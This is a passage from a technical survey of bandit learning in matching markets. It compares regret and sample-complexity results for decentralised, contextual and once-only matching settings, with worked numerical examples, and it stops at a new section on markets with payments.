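In related models, all players who pick the same arm lose, so they notice when they get in each other's way and can coordinate to avoid it. Regret per player in these models can be of order log T/Δ. In a matching market, the higher-ranked player wins the arm and may never know that someone else picked it.

The collision term is larger than the sampling term when N is greater than KΔ. With N = 5 employers, K = 100 workers and a gap of Δ = 0.1, the collision term is 500 log T and the sampling term is 1,000 log T. With 20 employers, the collision term rises to 2,000 log T and the sampling term stays the same, so collisions cause most of the regret.

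### How far newer analyses close the gap

With 5 employers, 100 workers and a gap of 0.1, the explore-then-Gale–Shapley bound is of order 10,000 log T, ten times the lower bound. Much of the difference arises because every employer must sample all the workers, even those they could quickly rule out, until they can rank their favourites.

For markets with a shared ranking, the method that Wang and Li analyse closes the gap, except for constants and the definition of Δ. It also works without a platform. Players review their choices at regular intervals, and a player who wants to change arms first proposes to every arm in turn. The resulting collisions alert the other players.

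*Improved Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Kong, Wang and Li, 2024) reduces the bound for general markets by mixing exploration with deferred acceptance. Players first explore only until each has found their favourite arm, discarding clearly worse arms along the way. They then carry out one step of deferred acceptance, after which accepted players stay with their favourite and rejected players explore to find their second favourite, and so on. The bound is of order N² log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ, or 3,500 log T in the example. With 20 employers it would be 41,000 log T, which is worse than the 10,000 log T of explore-then-Gale–Shapley. The newer method therefore has the better guarantee only when workers greatly outnumber employers.

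The remaining factor of N arises because each step of deferred acceptance can cause on the order of N log T/Δ² collisions, and the analysis allows for up to N steps. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could remove this factor or whether the lower bound is too low. Kong, Wang and Li show that even the central UCB platform achieves regret of N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ if the market satisfies the α-condition.

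The table compares these guarantees, which define Δ slightly differently. Some results use the smallest gap between any two arms, and others count only gaps near the top of a player's list.

| Method | Order of regret | What players observe | Δ known? | Unique stable matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central explore-then-commit, for comparison | K log T/Δ² | Own rewards; platform assigns arms | Yes | Not needed (optimal regret) |
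| Conflict-avoiding UCB, shared ranking | N²K log T/Δ² | Who won each arm | No | Yes |
| Conflict-avoiding UCB, general | log² T/Δ², with a constant exponential in N⁴ or more | Who won each arm | No | Not needed (pessimal regret) |
| Dropping arms (Sankararaman and colleagues) | NK log T/Δ² | Own results | No | Yes, from shared ranking |
| No signalling (Maheshwari and colleagues) | NK log T/Δ², with a factor that can be exponential in N | Own results | No | Yes, from α-reducibility |
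| Explore-then-Gale–Shapley (Kong and Li) | K log T/Δ² | Who won each arm | No, but T is | Not needed (optimal regret) |
| Successive selection (Wang and Li) | N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ | Who won each arm | No | Yes, from shared ranking |
| Step-by-step Gale–Shapley (Kong, Wang and Li) | N² log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ | Own results | No | Not needed (optimal regret) |

### Ties, and players who come and go

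If a player values two of their best arms equally, explore-then-Gale–Shapley never finishes exploring, because the confidence intervals never separate. Kong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Indifference*, avoid this with a different version of deferred acceptance and achieve regret of order NK log T/Δ², where Δ is the smallest nonzero gap. The bound therefore holds even when there are exact ties, but a very small nonzero gap, such as 0.001, still makes it large.

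Most of these methods also need all players to start together and share a round count. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Bandits without Global Clock for Dynamic Matching Market*, drop this requirement. In their simpler setting, players arrive at any time but never leave. Each explores the arms in a fixed cycle from a random starting point, and players at different points in the cycle do not collide. A player who loses at an arm keeps proposing to it for up to K rounds, by which time a rival who was only exploring should have moved on. If the player is still losing, they conclude that a rival the arm prefers has settled there, and they give up the arm for good. This is safe because new arrivals can only increase the competition. Regret is at most of order K² log T/Δ².

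Giving up an arm for good is unsafe because the rival who holds it may leave the market. Gao and colleagues therefore have players occasionally retry arms they had given up. In this second setting the arms must learn their preferences too, and regret is at most of order K T^(1−1/K) (log T)^(2/K)/Δ². This bound grows only slightly more slowly than T. With ten arms, a gap of 0.2 and an assumed value of one for the unstated constant, it exceeds T until the market has run for more than 10²⁷ rounds.

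This result is compatible with Uba and Yamaguchi's finding that no algorithm can cope with every pattern of arrivals and departures. Their example relies on a steady stream of newcomers, which a fixed Δ rules out in Gao and colleagues' setting. Because Δ also covers the gaps in how arms value players, and those values lie between 0 and 1, at most 1 + 1/Δ players can ever take part.

### Interviews as extra observations

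In all the methods so far, players learn about an arm only by matching with it. A player who has settled must therefore occasionally return to other arms to guard against a mistake, and these visits make regret grow with log T. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that regret can stop growing if players can also interview arms.

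In this model, the players are job seekers and the arms are firms. In each round, a player interviews at the firm they plan to apply to and at the next firm in a fixed rotation through all K firms. After t rounds, the player has interviewed at every firm about t/K times, regardless of where they have been working. By the error bound used earlier for explore-then-commit, the chance of ranking a given pair of firms wrongly is then at most about exp(−tΔ²/4K). Summed over all rounds, this means the player ranks that pair wrongly in at most about 4K/Δ² rounds on average, however long the market runs. With three firms and a gap of 0.2, that is about 300 rounds.

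Firms may be learning their preferences too, which can cause a deadlock. Suppose players p1 and p2 both prefer firm f1 to firm f2. Firm f1 hires p2 because it wrongly believes p2 is better than p1, so p1 goes to f2. When f1 discovers its mistake, p1 can't tell and doesn't reapply. Mirfakhar and colleagues solve this by letting f1 leave its post empty for a round. Player p2 then moves to f2, which prefers p2 and drops p1, and p1 returns to f1.

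The result depends on several assumptions:

- The same players and firms take part in every round, there are at least as many firms as players, and nobody is indifferent between two partners.
- Each player interviews at two firms in every round, and can apply only to a firm they have just interviewed with. General markets without coordination need three interviews.
- Firms never refuse an interview, and interviews cost nothing.
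- An interview is as informative as a round of actual work, with the same average and the same noise.
- If no central body assigns the interviews, everyone can see after each round which firms are vacant or, in the version without coordination, also which have changed whom they hired.
- Firms that are still learning are willing to leave a post empty for a round.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to accept. If a firm is more pleasant to interview with than to work for, more interviews only make applicants more confident in the wrong ranking. Applicants' complaints about video interviews suggest that interviews may be worst at revealing what applicants most need to know.

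A regret bound that does not grow with time can still be large. When a central body assigns interviews, regret is at most of order NK²/Δ², and the lower bound is of order NK/Δ². For N = 5 players, K = 100 firms and a gap of Δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 5 million, ignoring constants. The explore-then-Gale–Shapley bound is 10,000 log T, which is only about 140,000 after a million rounds. Without a central body, the bound rises to N⁴K²/Δ² in general markets if players coordinate through vacancies, and has an extremely large constant if they do not coordinate.

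### What a real labour market could provide

Employers normally know whether a worker accepted their offer, which is all that some of these methods require. But the methods treat a rejection as evidence that the worker preferred a rival, when the worker may just be on holiday. An employer who drops workers after such a rejection would lose good candidates.

It is harder for employers to see who hired whom. Kong and Li note that workers on Upwork, a freelance site, usually list recent jobs on their profiles, which might let an employer learn which rivals tend to win a worker. Conflict-avoiding UCB, however, requires employers to know who won each worker in the previous round, and the check in explore-then-Gale–Shapley works only if every employer sees the same complete record at the same time. Vacancies are easier to observe, since job boards show which posts are open without revealing who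 applied.

A shared ranking is plausible where workers care mainly about pay, but less so where they also care about the work or the location. The signalling methods rely on a less natural assumption, that competing employers will follow a common timetable and sometimes give up a hire just to send a message. Conflict-avoiding UCB has no separate phases to synchronise, which Liu, Ruan and colleagues count among its advantages.

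Learning this way takes too many rounds for most ordinary employment. Even in the market with three employers, exploration took about 33,000 rounds, which is conceivable for small online tasks but not for jobs that last months. Sites that handle so many tasks usually belong to a company that could publish match records and keep a common clock, but that company could just as well run the matching itself. Sankararaman and colleagues give three reasons against central matching. Participants may not want to share what they have learned, may not trust how a central body uses it, and may not report it truthfully.

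## How much data is needed to find a stable matching

An employer who hires someone new every week cares about how each week turns out, so regret is a natural measure of how well a platform serves them. In a trial period before a permanent job, though, ending up with the right match matters most. *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja, 2025) gives the example of Upwork, where employers typically start with short contracts and can extend them once they are confident in a worker. Methods designed for low regret suit these employers badly because the methods keep changing who works for whom.

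The alternative is to choose an acceptable probability of error, δ, and look for a method that finds a stable matching with probability at least 1 − δ from as few samples as possible. Because rewards during the trial do not count, the platform can try pairs it already expects to be unstable. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2025) notes that this may be unacceptable in some applications.

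Low regret does not guarantee stability either. Suppose p3 really did prefer a1 to a3 in the three-by-three market. The only stable matching would then be p1–a2, p2–a1 and p3–a3. If the platform chose p1–a1, p2–a2 and p3–a3, every player would do at least as well as in the stable matching, so nobody would have positive regret, but p3 and a1 would be a blocking pair. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (Hosseini, Roy and Zhang, 2024) uses a similar example to argue that stability should be the goal.

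### Which comparisons matter

A matching is stable if no player prefers another arm that would take them, meaning an arm that is unmatched or prefers them to its partner. To check this when the platform knows how the arms rank the players, each player needs to compare their partner only with those arms. Hosseini and colleagues call the player–arm pairs involved in these comparisons the envy-set.

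In the earlier market with three employers, every worker prefers p1 to p2 and p2 to p3, and the stable matching is p1–a1, p2–a2 and p3–a3. Workers a2 and a3 would both leave their employers for p1, so p1 must know that a1 is better than either. Only a3 would leave for p2, so p2 must know that a2 is better than a3. Nobody would leave for p3, so p3's preferences don't matter. The employers' full rankings would settle nine comparisons, but these three are enough to show that the matching is stable, and they involve only five of the nine employer–worker pairs.

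The smallest gap in this market is 0.2. The error bound used earlier for explore-then-commit implies that 410 samples of each pair give at least a 95% chance that all three comparisons are correct. This takes 2,050 samples for the five pairs, compared with 3,690 for all nine.

However, the trial is no shorter if the platform matches everyone at once in each round, because employer p1 still has to try each of the three workers 410 times, which takes 1,230 rounds. The amount of data a paper reports therefore depends on what it counts. Hosseini and colleagues count individual samples and Pagare and colleagues match one pair at a time, but Athanasopoulos and colleagues count whole matchings, each of which can give every player a sample.

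### Letting the arms propose

The platform does not know in advance which comparisons matter, because they depend on the matching it is trying to find. Hosseini and colleagues solve this by running deferred acceptance with the arms proposing, and collecting data only when a player has to choose between two arms. A player with only one proposal holds that arm without sampling it. If another arm proposes, the player samples whichever of the two has fewer samples so far, repeating until their confidence intervals no longer overlap, then keeps the better arm and rejects the other.

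With the three employers, all the workers propose to p1 first. The two that p1 rejects go to p2, and the one that p2 rejects goes to p3, who accepts without having tried anyone.

Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of E log(1/δ)/Δ² samples, where E is the number of pairs in the envy-set. Sampling all pairs equally takes on the order of NK log(1/δ)/Δ². The number of samples saved depends on the market. With 20 players and 20 arms, E can range from 0 to 381 out of 400. But with 5 employers and 100 workers, 95 workers are left unmatched and would take any job. Every employer must compare its partner with all 95, so the envy-set contains at least 480 of the 500 pairs and the method saves at most 4% of the samples.

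Having the arms propose can also make errors less harmful. Suppose two players both prefer a1, while a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2. The only stable matching is p1–a1 and p2–a2. If p1 wrongly ranks a2 first and the players propose, p1 gets a2 and p2 gets a1, which leaves p1 and a1 as a blocking pair. If the arms propose, a1 proposes to p1 and a2 proposes to p2, and both players accept, so the matching is stable despite p1's error.

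Hosseini and colleagues prove that this advantage holds in all markets that satisfy the α-condition, which have only one stable matching. For any estimates, if the matching is stable when players propose, it is also stable when arms propose. For other markets, they show only that their upper bound on the probability of instability is no higher when arms propose, so the probability itself could still be higher.

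They also simulated 200 random markets with 20 players and 20 arms. Their method was more likely to find a stable matching than either equal sampling or conflict-avoiding UCB. However, it is designed to find the stable matching that is best for the arms and worst for the players. In the three-by-three market, every arm has a different favourite, so the method stops without taking any samples, and p1 and p2 get their second choices.

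### The least data any method could need

Pagare and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples when one side's preferences are unknown. Before stopping, an algorithm must have enough evidence to rule out every market in which its chosen matching would be unstable. Suppose a player has sampled their partner n times and a rival arm m times, and the gap between them is Δ. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the evidence that the partner is better amounts to

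nmΔ² / 2(n + m)

This must reach about ln(1/δ) for every comparison that matters, and the lower bound is the smallest total number of samples that achieves it. Samples of a partner count towards all of that player's comparisons, so taking more of them reduces the total needed. With four equally close rivals, it is best to sample the partner twice as often as each rival.

The three employers need a minimum of about 414 ln(1/δ) samples in total, or 2,900 if δ is 0.001. Employer p1 needs about 100 ln(1/δ) samples each of a1 and a2, but only about 14 ln(1/δ) of a3, because the gap between a1 and a3 is 0.4. Employer p2 needs about 100 ln(1/δ) samples each of a2 and a3, and p3 needs none.

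Pagare and colleagues also give an algorithm whose average number of samples matches this lower bound, including its constant, as δ approaches zero. At each step, it finds the stable matching that the current estimates imply and the player whose place in it is least certain. That player then samples either their partner or the rival that is hardest to rule out, whichever brings the samples closer to the ideal split. In three kinds of market with five players and five arms, and δ set at 0.001, the algorithm stopped after about 1,000 to 1,900 samples, only 2% to 5% fewer than a simpler method that splits samples evenly between partners and rivals.

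These results assume that the market has only one stable matching. If there are several, any of them may be a correct answer, and the lower bound depends on which one is easiest to prove stable. Finding that matching may require searching through an enormous number of matchings. The algorithm also stops only when its estimates imply a single stable matching, so in the three-by-three market, which has two, it could not stop while its estimates were accurate. The assumption may still be close to the truth in some real markets, since Roth and Peranson found that almost no residency applicants had more than one possible stable partner.

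### When neither side knows its preferences

During a trial, the worker is usually learning about the employer too. This adds preferences to learn, but each match now provides two samples. A worker and an employer also cannot block a matching if either prefers their assigned partner, so the platform can rule out the pair by establishing whichever preference is easier to detect.

Suppose a market has two players and two arms, and p1 and a1 turn out to be each other's favourites. Any stable matching must pair them, which leaves p2 with a2. The platform never needs to learn what p2 and a2 prefer, and if it can try one pair at a time, it never needs to try them together. Pagare and colleagues prove a lower bound for this setting, again assuming a unique stable matching, and find that the best plan may never sample a pair that ends up matched. They have only experimental evidence that their algorithm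 comes close to this bound.

A platform can stop collecting data once it finds a super-stable matching, which, as described earlier, is stable however the comparisons left open by overlapping confidence intervals are resolved. Robert Irving introduced the idea in 1994 for people who are indifferent between some partners. As long as the true averages lie inside their intervals, which happens with high probability, the true rankings are among those still possible, so a super-stable matching is stable under them. If the platform instead resolves the open comparisons arbitrarily and runs deferred acceptance, the resulting matching has no such guarantee.

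Basu's platform in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* uses this test and does not assume a unique stable matching. Its matching is unstable in O(K log T/Δ²) rounds, where Δ is what Basu calls the admissible gap. This is the smallest gap the platform has to detect if it relies on the easiest set of comparisons that proves some matching stable. The admissible gap can be much larger than the smallest gap in the market.

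In Basu's example, every player i values arms i and i + 1 (arm 1 for the last player) almost equally and far above the rest. Arm i + 1 strongly dislikes player i but hardly distinguishes between the others. Matching each player i with arm i is stable whichever of the two arms the player prefers, because arm i + 1 would refuse player i. With one choice of values, the admissible gap is about 0.97 and the smallest gap is at most 0.01. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting the smallest gap would take over 9,000 times as much data as detecting the admissible gap.

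In *Islands of Stability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt super-stability to platforms where the only feedback is which of two partners did better. They consider every way of completing the unfinished rankings. Each completion has a set of stable matchings, and they group sets that share a matching into "islands". The algorithm stops when one matching belongs to every set, which makes that matching super-stable. Until then, it chooses comparisons that help distinguish between islands and can leave other comparisons unsettled.

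The main obstacle is the number of possible completions. With five participants on each side and no data, there are 120¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁰. The algorithm collects data until this number falls within a set limit before it starts to build islands. A platform can use Irving's procedure to check quickly for a super-stable matching without listing the completions, but the islands help it decide what to compare next. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops no later than one that learns every ranking, but they do not prove how much sooner it stops. They also tested it on matching language models to tasks. Models and tasks ranked each other by the same compatibility scores, which guarantees a single stable matching, so the test does not show how well the method handles markets with several stable matchings.

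### Finding the best stable matching for the players

Super-stability does not distinguish between good and bad stable matchings. Athanasopoulos and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call a probably correct optimal stable matching. An algorithm meets this goal if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns the stable matching that is best for every player.

Their 2025 paper covers markets where only the players' preferences are unknown. It shows that an algorithm can stop sampling once it has determined each player's ranking down to their partner, because player-proposing deferred acceptance never uses the rest of the list. In simulations with up to 20 participants on each side, this rule saved samples when the gaps were largest near the top of players' lists, but hardly any when the gaps were in random order. An adaptive version that sampled only the arms still relevant to the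 current matching did better in both cases, but Athanasopoulos and colleagues have no bound on how many samples it needs.

The platform sometimes needs even less than rankings down to the partner. In *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis (2026) look for a pervasive stable matching, which is the players' best stable matching under every ranking still consistent with the data. The table shows how many comparisons each goal requires in the three-by-three market if the platform knows the arms' rankings.

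| What the platform establishes | Comparisons needed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Some stable matching (the players' worst) | 0 |
| That p1–a1, p2–a2, p3–a3 is stable | 3 |
| That it is also the players' best | 4 |
| Each player's ranking down to their partner | 6 |
| Every player's full ranking | 9 |

To prove that p1–a1, p2–a2, p3–a3 is stable, the platform must know that p1 prefers a1 to a2, p2 prefers a2 to a1, and p3 prefers a3 to a1. But p2 might still like a3 best and p3 might like a2 best. If p1 also liked a1 best, giving all three players their favourites would be the best stable matching. Learning that p3 prefers a3 to a2 rules this out.

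One of these comparisons, p3's between a3 and a1, may require many samples. If the gap is only 0.05, as in the earlier simulation, then under the error bound the platform needs about 4,800 samples of each arm to reduce the chance of getting the comparison wrong to 5%. The platform can skip these samples if any stable matching will do, but p1 and p2 then stay with their second choices. Whether the extra data are worth collecting depends on how long the final assignment will last and how much p1 and p2 would gain.

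The 2026 algorithm allows for uncertainty on both sides and any number of stable matchings. In each round, it samples all the pairs that still have unsettled comparisons, using as few matchings as possible, and it stops as soon as a pervasive stable matching exists. Stopping then can save many matchings. If, in the market where p1 and a1 are each other's favourites, their gaps are 0.5 and those of p2 and a2 are 0.05, the formulas for equal sampling with δ at 0.1 give 282 matchings to resolve only the larger gaps and about 28,000 to learn every ranking. Unlike the new algorithm, equal sampling requires the platform to know the relevant gap in advance.

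Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random markets of each size, and it found the players' best stable matching every time. Stopping early and dropping settled pairs each substantially reduced the number of matchings. They also tried super-stable matchings as a shortcut. Once the platform has found one, players can stop sampling arms they like less than their partner in it, since their best stable partner must be at least as good. This removed many pairs but hardly shortened the trial, because the number of matchings depends on whichever participant still has the most partners to try. They also proved a lower bound for finding the players' best stable matching, but no known algorithm reaches it.

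## Learning from earlier participants when each person matches only once

Even the most efficient trial described so far would require employer p1 to hire worker a1 about 700 times to keep the chance of error at 0.1%. But a medical graduate takes only one residency, which lasts for years, and finds out whether it suits them long after the match is over. This is the main objection to repeated-matching models like the one Liu and colleagues proposed.

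Limited places make the problem worse, because a worker who isn't hired can't learn how well the job would have suited them, as Ferdowsian notes in *Transient Matching*.

Each person matches only once, but the market matches thousands of people, so the usual approach is to use earlier participants' outcomes to improve later matches. Kasy and Teytelboym (2022), in *Matching with semi-bandits*, apply this idea to refugee resettlement, social housing and foster care. Their algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each unknown return and chooses the matching that would be best if those values were right. They prove a bound on the agency's expected regret, but a family whose poor placement helped the agency learn does not get a second placement.

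Any such method needs people to have something in common, and the proposals differ mainly in what that is.

### Types of worker

*Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2017) assumes that workers come in a few types. Each worker arrives at a platform, does N jobs and leaves. The platform knows the type of every job and how likely each type of worker is to succeed at it, but not the type of a new worker.

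In one of their examples, half the workers are experts and half are novices. There are enough easy jobs for 60% of the workers and enough hard jobs for 60%. Experts do slightly better at easy jobs than at hard ones, and novices do far better at easy jobs than at hard ones. A platform that knew everyone's type would give easy jobs to all the novices and a fifth of the experts, and hard jobs to the other experts. One more easy job would let one more expert switch, adding 0.1 to the total payoff, so the shadow price of an easy job is 0.1. The platform subtracts this price from the payoff whenever it considers giving someone an easy job, to account for the other workers who could have used that job.

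Shadow prices also show which mistakes matter. A novice whom the platform takes for an expert loses 0.8 on every hard job. An expert whom it takes for a novice loses almost nothing, because some experts have to do easy jobs anyway. The platform therefore needs much stronger evidence to call someone an expert. Its method has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** The platform first guesses, giving the worker random types of job until one worker type is at least log N times as likely as any other. It then tries to confirm the guess with the mix of jobs that loses the least payoff for the information gained. It stops when the guess is N times as likely as every type for which the resulting jobs might be wrong.
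2. **Exploitation.** The platform treats the label as correct and gives the worker the jobs with the highest payoff after shadow prices. It splits ties so that no type of job runs out.

In a second example, both types succeed at easy jobs with probability 0.6, while experts succeed at hard jobs with probability 0.8 and novices with probability 0.1. Suppose each worker does 30 jobs, so the thresholds are about 3.4 and 30. One success at a hard job makes a new worker 8 times as likely to be an expert as a novice. A second raises this to 64, which is above 30 and so confirms the worker as an expert. Confirming a novice takes three failures in a row. Easy jobs don't help tell the types apart, so novices have to try hard jobs, with an average loss of 0.5 per hard job. Johari and colleagues prove that in markets like this one the average loss per job must be at least of order log N/N, and that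 their method achieves the best possible constant as N grows.

They also simulated 350 random markets with three types of worker, three types of job and 30 jobs per worker. A version of the method adapted to short careers earned 94% of what a platform that knew everyone's type could have earned. A UCB method that learned about each worker from scratch earned 80%. Most of this difference probably comes from knowing how each type performs, since a simple greedy method with the same knowledge earned 93%.

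Thirty jobs is far fewer than 700, but the method still needs each worker to do more than one. If every worker in the second example did a single job, the best the platform could do is fill the easy jobs and send everyone else to hard ones. This would earn 0.54 per worker, compared with 0.70 if the platform knew their types. Records of earlier workers would not help, because nothing distinguishes one newcomer from another. The method also cannot handle a worker who fits none of the types, and because it never returns anyone to exploration, a novice who improves keeps getting easy jobs.

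### Known characteristics

Contextual models use information that is available before the match. They usually assume that the value of arm j to player i is a weighted sum of the arm's known characteristics:

value = θ(i, 1) · x(j, 1) + … + θ(i, d) · x(j, d)

Here x(j, 1) to x(j, d) are the d characteristics of the arm, and the weights θ describe the player's tastes. The platform can observe the characteristics but has to learn the weights.

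For example, suppose residents care about the quality of training and closeness to home, and the weights are the same for all residents. Programme A scores 1 for training and 0 for closeness, and its residents report an average satisfaction of 0.6, so the weight on training is 0.6. Programme B scores 0.5 and 1, and its residents report 0.7, so the weight on closeness is 0.4. The platform can then predict for applicants that programme C, which scores 0.8 and 0.5, will be worth 0.68, even though no one has worked there yet.

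Now suppose that half the residents put a weight of 0.9 on training and 0.1 on closeness, and the other half put 0.3 on training and 0.7 on closeness. If each programme had received equal numbers of both types, its average report would be the same as before.

| Programme | Training, closeness | Pooled estimate | Value to training-minded residents | Value to home-minded residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
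| A | 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.5, 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The pooled estimate ranks B first, although B is the best of the three for the home-minded half and the worst for the other half. More data would make the estimate more precise without changing this ranking.

Self-selection causes a different error. If earlier residents had roughly known their tastes, the training-minded would have gone to A and reported 0.9, and the home-minded would have gone to B and reported 0.85. The platform would calculate weights of 0.9 and 0.4 from these reports and predict 0.92 for C, so C would look like the best programme for everyone although it is nobody's first choice.

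Estimating separate weights for each player avoids both errors. *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (Lin, Mauras and colleagues, 2026) does this for a central platform where the arms' characteristics change every round, as jobs on a freelance site do. The platform explores whenever some player's value for an available arm is still too uncertain, and otherwise runs deferred acceptance on the estimates. If too many rankings remain unclear, it starts a new learning phase with a stricter standard of precision.

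Regret over T rounds is at most of order log² T/Δ², where the differences between arms exceed Δ in all but a small share of rounds. The amount of exploration depends on the number of characteristics and players but not directly on the number of arms. However, when characteristics vary at random, some rounds will have near-ties. If the probability of a gap below any given size is at most a constant times that size, regret over a long period grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million. Lin and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a slower rate.

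They tested the method with four players, four arms and three characteristics over 200,000 rounds. It had lower regret than two explore-then-commit methods when the characteristics provided little information about some of the weights. When the characteristics were more varied, it did about as well as one of them. All four players had the same weights, but the platform still learned each player's weights separately.

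This makes the method robust to unusual tastes, but it only transfers knowledge between arms. A resident's one match gives a single equation for two unknown weights. To help people who match only once, a platform would have to assume that applicants with the same background share weights, or ask applicants questions and use a predictive model to fill in the rest.

### Acceptance rates from earlier years

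Some participants know whom they want but not who will accept them. A college can rank its applicants, but it must make offers without knowing which other colleges they prefer or have heard from. Its applicants enrol only once, but the college makes offers every year. *Learning Strategies in Decentralized Matching Markets under Uncertain Preferences* (Dai and Jordan, 2020) uses the college's past offers to estimate how likely applicants are to accept.

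A student's value to a college is v + e, where v is a score that every college sees, such as a test result, and e is a fit that only this college sees, such as the quality of an essay. The chance of acceptance, π(s, v), depends on the score and on the college's popularity that year, s. It does not depend on the fit, since rival colleges cannot see it. Dai and Jordan estimate the log odds

f(s, v) = ln[π(s, v) / (1 − π(s, v))]

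by fitting a smooth curve to past acceptances and refusals. The method gives similar estimates for similar scores and similar levels of popularity, and a penalty keeps the curve from following every accident in the data.

With data from T past years, the bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to (T/log T)^(−2r/(2r+1)), where r measures how smooth the true curve is. For the least smooth curves the theorem allows (r = 1), the bound would not fall to half its year-10 level until about year 47. The theorem applies only when T is large, but this example suggests that a method that learns from annual cohorts can improve only slowly.

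The college then admits students in order of v + e until the number it expects to enrol reaches its quota. This is close to the best it can do if it knows its popularity. If it doesn't, it has to weigh empty places against the risk of enrolling too many. Dai and Jordan note that Princeton enrolled so many students in 1995 that it had to put up mobile homes.

Suppose a college has 100 places and values every student at 1. It is equally likely to have a popular year, when students accept 50% of its offers, or an unpopular one, when they accept 40%. Planning for the average of 45% means making about 222 offers. If the penalty for each student over the quota is 3, 222 offers are worth about 83 on average, while 200 offers are worth 90. If the penalty is 1.5, 222 offers are worth about 92, while 250 are worth about 94. Planning for the average ignores the penalty, but the best number of offers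 depends on it. Dai and Jordan therefore choose the level of popularity to plan for by balancing the value of additional students against the expected penalty.

In their simulations, this strategy earned colleges more than planning for average popularity, admitting only as many students as there were places, or favouring students likely to accept. But the ten levels of popularity used in the test years had all appeared in the training data, so the strategy was never tested on a new one.

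Dai and Jordan used real data to test something narrower, the assumption that a college's popularity varies from year to year. They examined the share of admitted students who enrolled at 37 US colleges from 2015 to 2017, and found statistically significant changes at 13. This supports the assumption but does not show that the strategy would have improved any college's admissions. Colleges that admitted more students were more likely to show a significant change, perhaps partly because small changes are easier to detect in large groups.

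Students' idiosyncratic tastes do little harm here, because the college needs to know only what share of them will accept, and individual differences average out. The estimates fail if that share changes for reasons the model leaves out, such as a rival offering larger scholarships. The acceptance curve also depends on how other colleges choose their students, so it can go out of date if they all adopt a new strategy.

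### Learning during the relationship

A person who matches once may still be able to leave. Zong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Match*, simulate a labour market in which workers and firms learn about each other both before and after hiring. Each step, which could represent a month, goes as follows:

1. Unmatched workers and firms propose interviews, and each accepts at most one. An interview gives both sides a noisy view of the other's hidden profile.
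2. Unmatched workers propose to firms that have interviewed them, and the firms accept or reject.
3. Either side can end an existing match. Pairs that stay together earn a reward.

The reward depends on how much of the partner's profile has emerged, which is a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−λ · tenure)) plus noise. With λ = 1, this fraction is 50% at the start, 73% after one step and 95% after three. The formula covers both learning about a partner and becoming more productive together, so the simulation cannot separate the two.

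Zong and colleagues compared two methods in markets with five workers and five firms over 200 steps, and with 20 of each over 600 steps. The first, an explore-then-commit method, tries every pair on a schedule. In the second, each participant uses reinforcement learning, which improves a decision rule by trial and error, to decide whom to interview, whom to match with and when to leave.

Reinforcement learning produced higher total rewards and lower regret in both markets. Its regret was about half that of the scheduled method even in a small market with almost no noise, which should have favoured the scheduled method. But it did worse on what Zong and colleagues call friction loss, which compares the true stable matching with the one that participants' current beliefs would produce. In the low-noise market, this loss reached about 400 with reinforcement learning but was almost zero with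 the scheduled method. Zong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces friction loss over time, but the scheduled method had the lower loss in every comparison.

The learners interviewed few partners and then stayed in promising matches for a long time. This works well because matches improve the longer they last, but it leaves most alternatives unexplored. A resident could likewise do well at a programme and never discover that another would have suited them better.

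The comparison also favoured reinforcement learning in two ways. The scheduled method recorded a reward only when a match formed, so it never used what a longer match revealed. The learners had practised on many earlier markets with different participants, so they started with experience of how to search, though they knew nothing about the people they would meet. That experience is useful only if new participants resemble the simulated ones and can act on what they learn, which is much harder for a resident who would have to arrange a transfer.

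### When preferences change

In contextual models, a player's ranking can change even if their tastes do not, because the arms' characteristics change. A platform that knows the weight each player gives each characteristic can recalculate the ranking immediately. Without a platform, players must repeat up to N² rounds of proposals, or 400 for 20 players. If rankings change more often than every N² rounds, the players may never settle, and regret can grow in proportion to time, according to *Competing Bandits in Decentralized Contextual Matching Markets* (2024).

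The 2024 paper therefore assumes a fixed number of possible environments, each with its own rankings, so that players can reuse what they have learned when an environment returns. In the decentralised version of Lin and colleagues' method, players must also be able to tell environments apart by their own rankings, but they do not need to know how many environments there are.

They also study a central platform where the characteristics can change in any way, even one that creates a near-tie in every round. They keep regret to about T^(2/3) by lowering the benchmark in rounds with near-ties. With four players, each player's benchmark in those rounds is a quarter of the value of their best approximately stable partner.

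Changes in the weights themselves are harder to handle because they make old data misleading. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that limits either how many times preferences can change or how far they can drift in each round. Without such a limit, past matches may provide no information about the next one.

Even slow drift in a programme's value limits what a clearinghouse can learn from earlier cohorts. Suppose a programme takes ten residents a year, their reports of satisfaction have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the programme's average value to new residents rises by 0.02 a year. Predicting next year's average value from last year's reports alone gives a typical error of about 0.10. Averaging three years of reports reduces the error to 0.07, but averaging ten raises it to 0.11, because the oldest reports reflect the programme's value a decade ago. A simple average cannot get the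 error below about 0.07, however many years of records are available, so the clearinghouse cannot use it to reliably rank two programmes whose values differ by less than that.

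## Learning in markets with payments

An employer who keeps losing a worker to a rival can offer more money. The bandit models described so far leave this out because participants can only accept or reject each other. When participants can also pay each other, the definition of a stable matching changes, and a platform that is still learning their preferences needs a different way to measure its mistakes.

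### Stability when people can pay

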